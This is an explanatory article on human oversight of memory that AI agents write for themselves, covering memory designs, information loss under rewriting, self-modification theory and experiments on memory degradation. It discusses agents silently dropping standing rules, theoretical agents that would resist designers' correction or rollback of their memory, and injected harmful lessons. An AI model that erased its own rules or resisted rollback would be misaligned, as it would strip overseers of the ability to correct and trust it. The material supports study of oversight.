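# Human oversight of memory that AI systems write for themselves

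## What self-written memory is and what overseeing it involves

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks with tools such as a mail client, a file system or a web browser. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, such as facts about the people they work for, lessons from earlier mistakes and rules to follow. Often the model itself writes, edits, merges and deletes these notes. Human oversight of self-written memory means people's ability to see, refuse, correct and reverse such changes. It matters because the notes become part of the model's later input. If an edit drops a fact or garbles a rule, the agent works from the damaged version in the next session, possibly without anyone having read the edit.

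### Weights, context window, harness and memory

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. They hold the model's general knowledge and skills, and in most products they stay fixed while people use the model. Any information specific to the current task has to reach the model through its context window, the limited text it can process at one time. The harness is the software that runs the model's tools, stores its memory and selects what goes into the context window. Persistent memory is information that the harness stores outside the weights and that the model reads again in later sessions. It can be a database or a graph of linked facts, but a plain text file is enough.

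Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a simple case. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins with a fresh context window, and knowledge carries over through CLAUDE.md files, where people write instructions, and "auto memory", where Claude writes notes based on the user's corrections and preferences.

One reason to keep memory outside the weights is speed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can update a model's weights quickly enough to keep up with a working day. Memory outside the weights is also easier to oversee. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information between sessions, notes that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way one drops a row from a table, and that a change to the weights leaves no trail back to its source.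 With a text file, anyone can open it, find the offending line and delete it.

The other alternative is to skip the notes and put the agent's whole history into the context window, since some windows now hold one or two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) argues against this because models use the beginning and end of a long text well but lose material in the middle, rereading everything at every turn takes time and money, and histories contain outdated facts. If a user has moved from Berlin to Lisbon, the old address must be forgotten, overwritten or kept with a date, and in self-written memory the model usually makes that choice. The paper also warns that systems with near-perfect scores on recall questions can fall to 40–60% when they have to use the same facts inside a task. This warning applies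 to memory stores as much as to long windows.

### One turn of the cycle

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. An office assistant works for a mid-sized company and has one memory file with four entries:

- Rule: send no mail outside the company.
- Fact: invoices above 5,000 euros need Ms Lindt's approval.
- Fact: the sales team meets on Tuesdays at ten.
- Lesson: send reports to the sales team as PDF, because their tablets cannot open spreadsheets.

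A person dictated the rule. It is a standing rule, an instruction meant to hold until a person withdraws it. The lesson came from a task one Monday, when somebody asked the assistant to send the sales team a report. It sent a spreadsheet, two people replied that they could not open it, and it sent a PDF instead. The raw record is the unedited trace of that task, with every message and tool call. At the end of the task, the model read the raw record and its existing file, then wrote the lesson as a new entry. The following Monday, the harness loaded the file into the context window and the assistant sent a PDF straight away.

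In symbols:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), e(t))

Here M(t) is the memory before the update, e(t) is the new raw record, and U is the update the model makes. Hu and colleagues divide U into two steps. A formation operator F turns what a task produces into candidate entries. An evolution operator E then adds them to the existing memory, merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what looks useless, so that U(M, e) = E(F(M, e)). Hu and colleagues also define a retrieval operator R, which selects the part of the memory that fits the current situation. The agent's action depends on that selection, its current observation and its task.

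The formula doesn't guarantee that an old entry survives an update. M(t) is only an input to U, and U is a language model following a prompt, so it may carry out an instruction such as "keep everything important" well or badly. Each raw record enters the formula once, and unless the harness keeps a copy, the next update has access only to the previous update's version of it. An entry that R doesn't retrieve has no effect on the action, even if the file preserves it faithfully. The records also depend on the memory, because what the assistant does depends on what it reads in the file. A bad entry can therefore shape the experience from which the model draws its next lesson.

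### Rewriting, appending, consolidating, compacting

Four words describe what happens to the text, and people often use them loosely.

In-place rewriting replaces the old memory text with a new version at each update. Suppose the assistant tidies its file and shortens the lesson to "send reports as PDF". This is wrong for the accountants, who need the formulas in the spreadsheet. The new version also omits the clause about the tablets, and without that clause there is no way to notice the mistake. Experimenters have measured losses from repeated rewriting of this kind.

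Append-only storage adds entries and never changes or removes any. The original lesson stays word for word, but so does every outdated one, and the file grows until the harness can no longer load it all. Some designs fall in between. Graphiti, a memory system that Sheverev and colleagues tested, records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true, so the address in Berlin stays on file as a past address.

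Both of those terms describe how memory is stored, whereas consolidation changes its content by turning raw records into shorter, general lessons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an agent fails three times at a coding problem, rereads the three records, and stores the insight that it keeps forgetting to handle an empty input list. On the next attempt, it checks for one. The stored lesson no longer refers to the particular problem, which makes it useful elsewhere but also hard to check. A harness can append consolidated lessons to a growing list or overwrite earlier content with them, so even an append-only file may contain very lossy text.

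Compaction happens during a long task. When the working history is about to overflow the context window, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. The summary that the model reads in the fourth hour can omit an instruction that a user gave in the first, even if the memory file on disk has not changed.

### From 2023 to the memory files of 2026

Three designs from 2023 set the pattern, and they made quite different choices about what to throw away.

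*Generative Agents* (2023) populated a simulated village with characters run by a language model. Everything a character perceived went into a "memory stream", a list of timestamped observations. The harness scored every entry for recency, importance (the model's own rating from 1 to 10) and relevance to the present situation, then loaded the highest-scoring entries that fitted in the model's context window. Two or three times a simulated day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent entries. When one character was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he picked a fellow researcher if he had these conclusions to draw on, but otherwise picked the neighbour he ran into most often, a man he barely knew. Each conclusion was added to the stream with pointers to the observations behind it, and the original observations were kept, so the system consolidated its memory while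 preserving provenance, a record of where an entry came from.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a short post-mortem after each failed attempt, which the harness then placed in the prompt for the next one. The memory usually held one to three of these notes, and the model's weights never changed. With this memory, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks in a text-based household game. On question answering, the written reflections added 8 percentage points over showing the agent its latest raw record. This is decent evidence that written lessons can help an agent more than raw records do. However, the agents were retrying the same task, so a lesson that was wrong in general had little chance to cause harm on other tasks.

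*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. When the context window is nearly full, for example at 70%, the model receives a warning and can select information to save. When the window is full, the harness removes some of the messages, for example half, and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in a searchable store indefinitely. Access to that store seems to account for much of the system's accuracy. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of questions about earlier conversations correctly with only a lossy summary of them, and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full history.

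MemGPT also let the model edit a block of notes about the user and its own role, and Packer and colleagues presented it as an advantage that this happened "without any user intervention". The system instructions in the window, which told the model how to operate, were read-only, so MemGPT already distinguished text the model could rewrite from text it could not.

Later systems gave the model broader rights to edit its memory. Sheverev and colleagues describe two of them, A-MEM (2025) and Memory-R1 (2025). When a new note arrives, A-MEM rewrites the descriptions and tags of older notes linked to it. In Memory-R1, a model learns by trial and reward when to add, update or delete an entry, and the reward depends on whether later answers are correct. This reward gives the model no particular reason to preserve a rule like "send no mail outside the company", which only affects what the agent refrains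 from doing.

Sheverev and colleagues trace the memory files of coding agents back to MemGPT's principle that the agent manages its own memory. In Claude Code, that principle fits auto memory better than the CLAUDE.md files, which people write. Anthropic assigns instructions and rules to CLAUDE.md, and build commands, debugging insights and discovered preferences to auto memory. The office assistant instead keeps its rule in the same file as its notes, so the rule is open to the same edits.

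### Where people can step in

People can intervene in the cycle at four points: what the model writes, what the store keeps, what the harness loads, and what somebody can undo afterwards.

*What is written.* The harness can use an approval gate, which holds a proposed change until a person consents. The person needs to see the change itself, ideally as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions. For the office assistant, this would mean reading one short lesson on a Monday evening, but for an agent that updates its memory after every task, it could become a job in itself. Ding and colleagues call this check validation and found that it barely exists as a separate stage, because most systems that filter memories at all do so later, when they retrieve them.

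Overseeing what is kept involves deciding which entries the model may alter, how long the raw records last, and what must be deleted. Ding and colleagues discuss the memory sandbox, a 2023 interface in which users can view, edit and delete an agent's memories as objects on a screen. Deleting a memory there removes the visible object but not the summaries the system has already derived from it. If an employee has the assistant delete a private fact in May, a summary from April may still contain it.

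A memory entry affects the model only once it is in the context window. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of auto memory at the start of a session, so a note further down has no influence at that point. Finding the right sentence in the file therefore doesn't show that the model has seen it. Even when an entry is loaded, the model may not follow it. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats both kinds of memory as "context, not enforced configuration", and that blocking an action regardless of what Claude decides requires a hook, a piece of code that runs before the agent uses a tool. In the office example, the memory file contains an instruction not to send outside mail. A hook that rejects any address outside the company's domain would stop the mail even if that instruction were gone from the file. However, hooks suit rules that a program can test, and many useful rules, such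 as "be discreet about the merger", are hard to test that way.

*What can be undone.* Rollback restores an earlier version of the memory, so it works only if someone saved one. Developers have begun to save versions with Git, the version-control system that programmers use for code. Each saved version, with a note of what changed, is called a commit. Ding and colleagues distinguish three meanings of rollback: reverting a stored entry, compensating for a half-finished piece of work, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Only the first can be done by restoring text. If the assistant loses its rule on Wednesday, mails a price list to a competitor on Thursday, and someone restores Tuesday's file on Friday, the memory is repaired but the competitor still has the price list. Tracing the damage is possible only if the harness recorded, at the time of each action, which entries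 the agent relied on.

### How much research concerns governing or removing memory

Ding and colleagues tried to measure where researchers have put their effort. They began with 97 works, drawn from recent surveys and closely related papers, and followed citations two steps in each direction. They then searched in fifteen rounds, which brought the total to 435. The search covered January 2023 to June 2026, with some older foundational works. Most of the rounds went looking specifically for research on permissions, deletion, rollback and neighbouring topics in databases and distributed systems, so the collection should contain more of that work than a neutral sample would. The team then labelled each work with the stages of the memory cycle that it deals with. Set against the four points of intervention, the counts look like this (a single work can count in several rows):

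| Point of intervention | Stage in the survey | Works out of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| What is written | Write | 200 |
| | Validate | 87 |
| What is kept | Organise | 128 |
| | Update | 127 |
| | Forget | 66 |
| What is loaded | Retrieve | 269 |
| What can be undone | Audit (tracing which entries led to an action) | 88 |
| | Roll back | 27 |

About 62% of the works in the collection deal with retrieving memory, 15% with forgetting and 6% with rollback. Ding and colleagues found none that reports how often recovery succeeded after memory had become faulty, or what resources it required. The share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, although rollback alone stayed under 10%.

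The exact figures may be off. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and the two agreed on 82% of the individual decisions about stages. Corrected for chance, that is only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58). They agreed less on rollback, which both marked in only 11 of the 19 works where either did. But no plausible relabelling would close the tenfold gap between 269 and 27, particularly since the search was biased against finding such a gap. A more serious limit is that the survey counts publications. A company can add an undo button without writing a paper about it, so the survey is weak evidence about which features products have.

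Ding and colleagues also consider an objection to their own reading, that rollback may be rare because agents mostly hold disposable information, and a wrong preference needs only to be overwritten. They reply that this holds only where the information is short-lived or inconsequential. The office file contains some information that fits this description and some that doesn't. If the sales team's meeting moves to Wednesday, someone can simply type in the new day. But if the rule about outside mail is lost, someone has to notice that it is gone before they can type it back in.

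## Theory of information loss and self-modification through memory

When the office assistant shortened its lesson to "send reports as PDF", it deleted the clause about the tablets from its file. Whether a later update can restore the clause depends on what that update can read, and information theory describes this dependence exactly.

### Why an update cannot recover the past

Let X be the old raw records, from which the model built the current memory M(t). The next update produces M(t+1) from M(t) and the newest record, e(t). The mutual information I(X; M) is the number of bits by which reading M reduces a reader's uncertainty about X. Suppose two things hold:

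- The harness has discarded X, or at least doesn't show it to the model during the update.
- For a reader who already has M(t), the new record e(t) contains no further information about X.

X can then affect M(t+1) only by way of M(t), and the data processing inequality applies:

I(X; M(t+1)) ≤ I(X; M(t))

The proof is short. The chain rule for mutual information lets us add up, in either order, what the two versions together reveal about X:

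I(X; M(t)) + I(X; M(t+1) | M(t)) = I(X; M(t+1)) + I(X; M(t) | M(t+1))

The second term on the left is the information the new version adds for someone who already has the old one, and the two conditions make it zero. The information therefore falls by exactly the last term, which is what someone with only the new version could still learn about the past from the old one. This term is also a fair measure of the value of a saved commit. The term is zero for an append-only file, because the new version contains the old.

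The inequality rules out gains in information, but a rewrite need not lose any. A model could rephrase all four of the assistant's entries and keep every detail. A model can still add a plausible reason for the PDF lesson, such as that sales staff read reports on their phones, but that guess comes from general knowledge in its weights, not from what happened that Monday. A person reading the file cannot tell the guess from a remembered fact.

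The second condition holds more often than one might expect. On the following Monday the assistant sends a PDF because the lesson is in its file, and the new record shows that it did. Unless somebody in the sales team comments on the format, the record shows only that the assistant followed its file, even though it looks like confirmation of the lesson.

If the first condition fails, because the harness kept the raw records and the model rereads them, the memory can regain anything the records contain. Many agents keep the records, but rereading them for every query would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, having Claude Fable 5 write a fresh 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. An agent that always worked from the full history would need to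 do this each time. Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents therefore build each summary on the previous one, so the first condition holds in practice even though the records are on disk. Going back to the records is still cheap for a person repairing a memory, who would pay the $13 only once, after somebody has noticed a fault.

The second condition fails when the assistant can recover information about the past from its surroundings. *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future*, an essay on agents and memory, uses the example of a keyboard, which handles vast amounts of text but retains almost none of it, so any link between its past and future must pass through its surroundings. In the office, the two complaints about the spreadsheet are still in somebody's mailbox, and if the assistant sends another spreadsheet, it will probably get a third. Prohibitions are harder to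 recover this way. An assistant that obeys the rule against outside mail sends none, so later records contain no trace of the rule unless somebody happens to mention it, which often happens only after the assistant has broken it.

### How small losses multiply

An agent that rewrites its memory in place may do so after every task. If an entry survives each rewrite with probability 0.95, independently of the other rewrites, it survives n rewrites with probability 0.95^n. For 20 rewrites, or four working weeks at one a day, that probability is about 0.36. After 14 rewrites, the entry is more likely to be lost than kept. If the four entries in the office file also survive independently of each other, the chance that all of them survive 20 rewrites is under 2%. For a single entry to have a 95% chance of surviving 20 rewrites, the chance of losing it at each rewrite must be at most about 1 in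 390.

The 0.95 is only an illustration, and experimenters have since measured how fast real agents lose lessons. The assumption of independence is shakier, and actual survival can be higher or lower than it implies. Suppose half the entries are never lost and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.90. The average survival rate at the first rewrite is still 0.95, but after 20 rewrites about 56% of the entries remain, more than independence would imply, because most of the fragile entries are lost early. Erosion can instead lower survival, because once the PDF lesson has lost its reason, it looks more like clutter and the next update may be more likely to drop it.

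There is little theory on how fast information loss grows over repeated compactions. Tirmazi and colleagues prove their results for a single compaction and point out that this is the best case, since compacting the same material again can only discard more. They leave the growth of error over many compactions as an open problem. The makers of Codex evidently expect some growth, because the program shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

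Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that error grows faster than linearly when each summary overwrites the last. In their small test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model read a long document in chunks, with twelve facts scattered through it. When the model overwrote its working memory with summaries, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts at the end. When the harness archived every chunk and retrieved the relevant ones at question time, recall stayed near 95%. The data processing inequality would suggest a gap in this direction. But recall was already poor when the model rarely summarized, so the test is better evidence that overwriting loses facts than that the loss accelerates. The archive also had the advantage of storing everything.

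### What a size limit does to rare rules

Some loss is deliberate, because the context window is finite and an agent cannot load an endless file. Rate-distortion theory deals with this trade-off. It asks how few bits can represent a source if a certain amount of error is acceptable. In the standard definition, which *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) uses in its account of agent memory, the answer is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

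Here X̂ is the reconstruction of X, d scores how bad each error is, and the minimum runs over all ways of producing X̂ whose expected error is at most D. For agents, Colaco and Lahjouji turn the problem round. They fix the size and minimise the loss:

minimise E[loss on task Q, using memory Z], subject to size(Z) ≤ B

Z is the compacted memory and Q is a task that arrives later. A lower bound on the error also follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing from incomplete information. If the answer to a question is equally likely to be any of about a million numbers, it takes 20 bits to specify, and a memory that holds only 9 bits must lead to a wrong answer at least half the time, however capable the model reading it is.

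A memory file can hold far more than 20 bits, but its contents must be fixed before anyone knows which question will come up. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate the extra memory needed as the entropy of the question, meaning the number of bits needed to specify which question it is. That estimate seems much too low. With a thousand independent facts of 20 bits each, the entropy of the question is about 10 bits, but a memory that must answer any of the thousand questions correctly needs all 20,000 bits, compared with 20 if the question were known. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, an agent lists the software packages a project depends on, and someone may later ask whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security flaws. Since that list could contain any package, the memory has to specify the whole set of dependencies, which takes roughly as much space as storing them uncompressed.

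The same paper also gives an argument for letting a model reword its memory. Tirmazi and colleagues compare algorithms that keep a selection of the original items with algorithms that may write anything. They construct a task on n items for which selection needs n·log₂(n) bits and free writing needs only n, so with 1,024 items free writing takes a tenth of the space. This saving assumes an ideal writer. When they gave Anthropic's compaction endpoint 15,000 items and told it that the result would be used only to check whether an item was in the set, its later answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure for such checks, did far better in the same space. Checking set membership is an unusual task for a prose summariser, but the result shows how far a real one can be from the optimum.

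Even an ideal summariser, one that minimises expected loss, would remove some of the entries people care about most. Suppose the office file has room for one more line and there are two candidates. One is a rule that matters in 1 task out of 1,000, where leaving it out does 50 units of damage. The other is a formatting detail that matters in half of all tasks, where leaving it out does 1 unit of damage. Omitting the rule does an average of 0.05 units of damage per task and omitting the detail does 0.5, so the summariser keeps the detail. It would keep the rule only if the rule's absence did more than 500 units of damage.

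If the figures are right, keeping the detail and dropping the rule isn't a mistake. Over 1,000 tasks, the missing detail causes 500 units of harm in small annoyances and the missing rule causes 50. But nobody has the right figures for rare events. An agent that has done 200 tasks has an 82% chance of never having met one in which the rule mattered, and a method that estimates usefulness from experience would then value the rule at zero. Colaco and Lahjouji raise a related worry about agents trained by trial and reward to compact their own history, since that training improves the average case, while the failures at small budgets lie in the rare queries. Some harm also cannot be undone. A price list that reaches a competitor isn't equivalent to 50 badly formatted reports, and measuring both on one scale is a judgement that somebody should make deliberately.

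A worst-case criterion reverses the choice. The largest loss in a single task is 50 without the rule and 1 without the detail, so the rule stays. Tirmazi and colleagues consider both criteria. In what they call the stochastic regime, histories and queries come from a known distribution and the error is an average. In the oblivious adversary regime, an opponent who cannot see what the algorithm kept picks the history and the query, so a guarantee has to hold for every case. The second regime never needs less space than the first and often needs more. The worst-case criterion is also a crude guide to what to keep, because it ignores frequency. It favors a rule that matters once in a million tasks over any number of details that matter daily, and if there isn't room for every entry with a potential loss of 50, it doesn't help choose among the rest.

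A mixed criterion avoids most of this by reserving space for the entries that people have marked as standing rules and minimising expected loss over the remaining space. Pinning amounts to this, and measured rule losses during compaction suggest that the reserve is needed. The criterion depends on people marking the right entries. The proofs in *Context Compaction Theory* also do not cover an opponent who reads the compacted memory and then makes exactly the request that a missing rule used to forbid.

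### Editing memory as self-modification

The information left in memory also determines what the agent does. With the weights fixed, each version M of the memory file gives the agent a policy π_M, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Editing M to M′ replaces π_M with π_M′. If the agent deletes the instruction "send no mail outside the company", its behavior may change as much as if a programmer had altered its code.

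There is an objection to calling this self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) note in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that ordinary learning algorithms don't modify themselves in their framework, because such an algorithm follows one fixed policy that maps its whole history to an action, even though its response to a given situation changes as it learns. The office assistant fits that description too, if we count the model and its way of updating the file as a single policy. It is also correct to say that the assistant modifies itself when it edits the file. This second description is more useful for oversight, because people tested and approved the model together with a particular file, and the next edit changes that combination.

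A reader's comment on *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* proposes modeling such an agent by treating its memory as part of its environment, with reading and writing among its possible actions. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) studied agents whose memory the environment can change at any step. These agents have unlimited computing power and code that nobody can alter, and they act as if the memory were true. Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent could detect the tampering.

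An agent can sometimes detect a false memory by going through its remembered observations and working out what it would have done at each point. If the remembered actions differ, the memory is false. But this test misses many changes. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the memory grow for a number of steps, deletes the later half of the new part, changes the last remaining observation, and then repeats the process. Every remaining action is one the agent would have taken, so it does not detect the changes, and their number grows in proportion to time.

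A reliable clock prevents crude truncation, since the number of steps the agent remembers must then match the time elapsed. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that an agent that seeks reward and one that seeks accurate predictions can still be deceived indefinitely, because their behaviour eventually becomes predictable enough to forge. An agent that always acts to learn something new could be deceived only a finite number of times. They also prove that randomness can help. In one environment, the agent keeps returning to the same memory and is rewarded only for departing from an earlier action. A deterministic agent repeats the same action forever and gets no reward, while one that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin is rewarded about half the time.

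The environment in these proofs is built to deceive. When an assistant edits its own file, a careless summary can leave something out without anyone intending it, and the omission still passes the consistency test. If the rule about outside mail is removed, the other three entries still fit together. The test also works less well for language models, because they choose their actions partly at random and their conduct depends on the file being tested. In March the assistant sent a spreadsheet because it had no lesson about PDFs. In June, with the lesson in its file, it might judge that the March record describes something it would never do. Orseau and Ring list both difficulties, random policies and agents whose code has changed, among the questions they leave open. Their companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removes the protected code as well and has the environment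 carry out all the agent's computations. A person who reads only the current file is in no better position than the agent to spot the missing rule. Spotting it requires a copy of the earlier version, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

### Agents that do not foresee the effects of their notes

Everitt and colleagues asked instead whether an agent would want to change itself. In their model each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or the utility function it will have at the next step. (A utility function assigns a number to each possible history according to how desirable it is.) The agent can make any change at any time, always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and has access to its full history. Its beliefs about the world don't depend on the changes it makes. What happens then depends on how it evaluates the future:

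| Type of agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have later | Either | Adopts a goal that every outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | Is indifferent between changing and not changing |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one the change would install | Makes only harmless changes |

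Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug through which it can reset its own utility function to a constant 1. The hedonistic version does so and then has no reason to win. The realistic version predicts that its successor would play badly, which is worse by its current utility function, so it leaves the function alone. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts does equally well by the original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would not modify its utility function, but it assumed that the agent makes a change only if the change is a strict improvement. The later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

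An assistant that writes a lesson to memory most resembles the ignorant agent, because it is responding to a prompt that asks what it learned, and nothing in that step computes how the note will change its later behaviour. The theorem for ignorant agents shows that such an agent values a harmful edit and a harmless one equally, so something else decides between them. It doesn't predict that the agent will harm itself. For a language model, the deciding factors would be the wording of the prompt, habits from training and the memory's size limit, which favours deletion. An agent that keeps its own definition of a finished task in memory, and is free to relax it, roughly corresponds to the hedonistic case.

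A language model isn't wholly ignorant, since it can probably work out, if somebody asks, what deleting the rule about outside mail might lead to. One might hope that an agent with fairly good foresight would be fairly safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that this doesn't follow. They consider an agent whose choices at the start fall short of the best possible by at most ε, where the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step. A loss of δ at step t weighs only γ^(t−1)·δ at the start. The agent can therefore accept any later loss up to

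δ = ε / γ^(t−1)

and still be within ε of the optimum by its own reckoning. With γ = 0.9 and utility between 0 and 1 per step, the most there is to lose is 10. An ε of 0.1 permits a loss of 0.74 at step 20 and of everything by step 45. These are worst cases, which Tětek and colleagues show to be attainable but don't present as a forecast.

They also show that if the agent optimises perfectly and merely has somewhat wrong beliefs or goals, its losses don't grow over time, because it never makes a change that looks bad by its own nearly correct standard. But this result assumes that self-modification leaves beliefs alone, and in a memory file the beliefs are part of what the agent edits. If the assistant drops the line about Ms Lindt, it begins the next session with a worse picture of how invoices work and bases its next notes on that picture. None of these theorems covers self-modification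 combined with faulty memory. Orseau and Ring allow a faulty memory but protect the agent's code, while Everitt and Tětek with their colleagues allow changes of policy but give the agent a perfect record of its history.

Everitt and colleagues point out that even the realistic type of agent will resist its designers' attempts to change its utility function if they gave it the wrong one. It would have the same reason to resist a rollback of its memory.

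Tětek and colleagues leave human correction out of their model, but one of their inequalities is relevant to it. If the agent's first policy would still be within ε of the best in the present situation, going back to it loses at most ε, and can gain far more than that if later versions have deteriorated. This is about the closest the theory comes to an argument for rollback. The same guarantee doesn't apply to real memory files, because the restored policy in the model still has the full history to draw on, whereas an assistant restored to its file from May also loses whatever it correctly learned in June.

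## Experiments on memory that agents repeatedly rewrite

The data processing inequality means that rewriting cannot add information, but it does not determine how quickly a real model loses a lesson or how much worse the agent then performs. Since 2025, researchers have studied both by having agents update their notes over dozens or hundreds of tasks and measuring their performance along the way.

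### A memory that shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122

AppWorld is a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, files, music and payments. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used it to study Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites its whole collection of strategies at each step. After 60 steps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. An agent with no memory scored 63.7%.

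Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. It is a single case, and it isn't obvious why the agent did worse with 122 tokens of notes than with none. But it shows that an agent can lose its memory suddenly. The memory was still useful after sixty rewrites, and the next one removed over 99% of the text. This is about the easiest kind of damage to catch, since even a simple program that compares file sizes would detect it.

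Brevity bias, the tendency of repeated optimisation to produce short, generic text, is harder to notice. Gao and colleagues had seen it in programs that improve prompts for writing software tests, which kept producing near-identical instructions such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That instruction is nearly useless, but a reviewer who checks only whether each line is true would approve it and miss the details that had been lost.

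### Itemised updates

Their remedy, ACE, stores the memory as a list of separate items. Each item contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. One model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks the items that were useful or misleading. As the Reflector, it reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons from it. As the Curator, it writes only the new items. Ordinary code then merges them into the list, so the model has no chance to reword the old ones.

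The list can still shrink, because a program compares the items by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or only when the list outgrows the context window. In the office file, "send reports to the sales team as PDF" and "send reports to the accountants as spreadsheets" are similar enough that this step could remove one of them.

On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector was given the correct answers, and to 57.2 when it was told only whether the agent's code had worked. To measure the effect of the incremental updates, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE with and without them on the easier half of the benchmark. The agent completed 63.7% of tasks with no memory, 67.3% with ACE but no incremental updates, and 76.2% with full ACE. The incremental updates therefore accounted for 8.9 of the 12.5 points gained.

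Small updates protect old items from rewording, but new items can still be false. FiNER is a test in which the model labels figures in financial reports with one of 139 types. When ACE learned during the test without access to correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. On a second financial test, which involved calculations, it rose from 67.5% to 78.5% under the same conditions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also instructed the Reflector to produce harmful lessons on FiNER. Accuracy was 66.7% when it did so at every step and 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step, compared with 78.3% without sabotage. This is reassuring about average performance but less so about any single lesson, since a memory can contain many deliberately harmful lessons and still produce good scores.

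### The same records, summarised at once or bit by bit

ACE's results suggest that rewriting is harmful, but the experiments changed several things at once and ended fairly early. A different group, despite the shared surname, took up the question in May 2026. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, held the raw records fixed and varied how the model turned them into lessons. They used three conditions:

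- One-pass: the model reads the whole pool of records and writes the memory once.
- Grouped: the model does this separately for each type of task, and the harness joins the results.
- Streamed: the model receives the records in batches and updates the memory after each batch, as a working agent would have to.

In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, memory that the model updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than memory it wrote in one pass from the same records. Grouping records by task type worked better than pooling all types, and updating from batches of mixed types worked worse than updating from batches of one type. The records were the same each time, so the differences must come from how the model updated its memory.

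Streaming often helps at first. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments in text, scores peaked around step 20 and then declined until the test ended at step 100, sometimes to below the score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, lessons from 8 examples gave a score of 0.64, while lessons from 128 gave 0.20, the same as without memory. Someone who tested the agent early would have approved a process that later lowered its scores.

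Starting with a good memory doesn't prevent this. In one ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4 wrote the initial memory and a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept updating it from the same pool of records. The scores of all three models that used the memory declined, sometimes sharply from one check to the next. A harness that uses a cheaper model for note-keeping to save money carries the same risk.

### Nineteen problems that GPT-5.4 had already solved

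The paper's best-known result comes from ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and writes a program that applies it. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues then showed it the same puzzles one at a time, each with its correct solution, and had it update its memory after each one. After ten rounds, they retested it with the memory in its context window, and it solved 10 of the 19. It solved 18 with a memory written in one pass.

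The published percentages for this result conflict. In the version online in late August 2026, the abstract gives GPT-5.4's failure rate on the puzzles as 54%, the introduction gives it as 46%, and a later passage reports that its accuracy fell to 54%. Solving 10 out of 19 is an accuracy of 52.6% and a failure rate of 47.4%. The model therefore solved slightly more than half, and the abstract apparently reports its accuracy as a failure rate.

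The fall from 100% also exaggerates the damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose those puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. When they repeated the test ten times, the one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and the streamed memory 55.8%, a gap of about 14 points.

They also ran a wider set of 33 puzzles ten times. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streamed updates, and 38.5% after ten rounds. They had chosen the puzzles based on results from the runs without memory, so the 58.5% is probably a little too high, too. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from runs with memory. It is also about three times the spread between runs, which makes it the most convincing result in the paper. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten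 runs.

Another possible explanation is that the context window had become too full. Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded GPT-5.4's prompt with unrelated puzzles and found that lengthening it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered its score by only 3.6 points. This compares a long prompt with a much longer one, so it doesn't show that the first 99,000 tokens did no harm. But the collapsed memories were often tiny, and overcrowding can't explain those failures.

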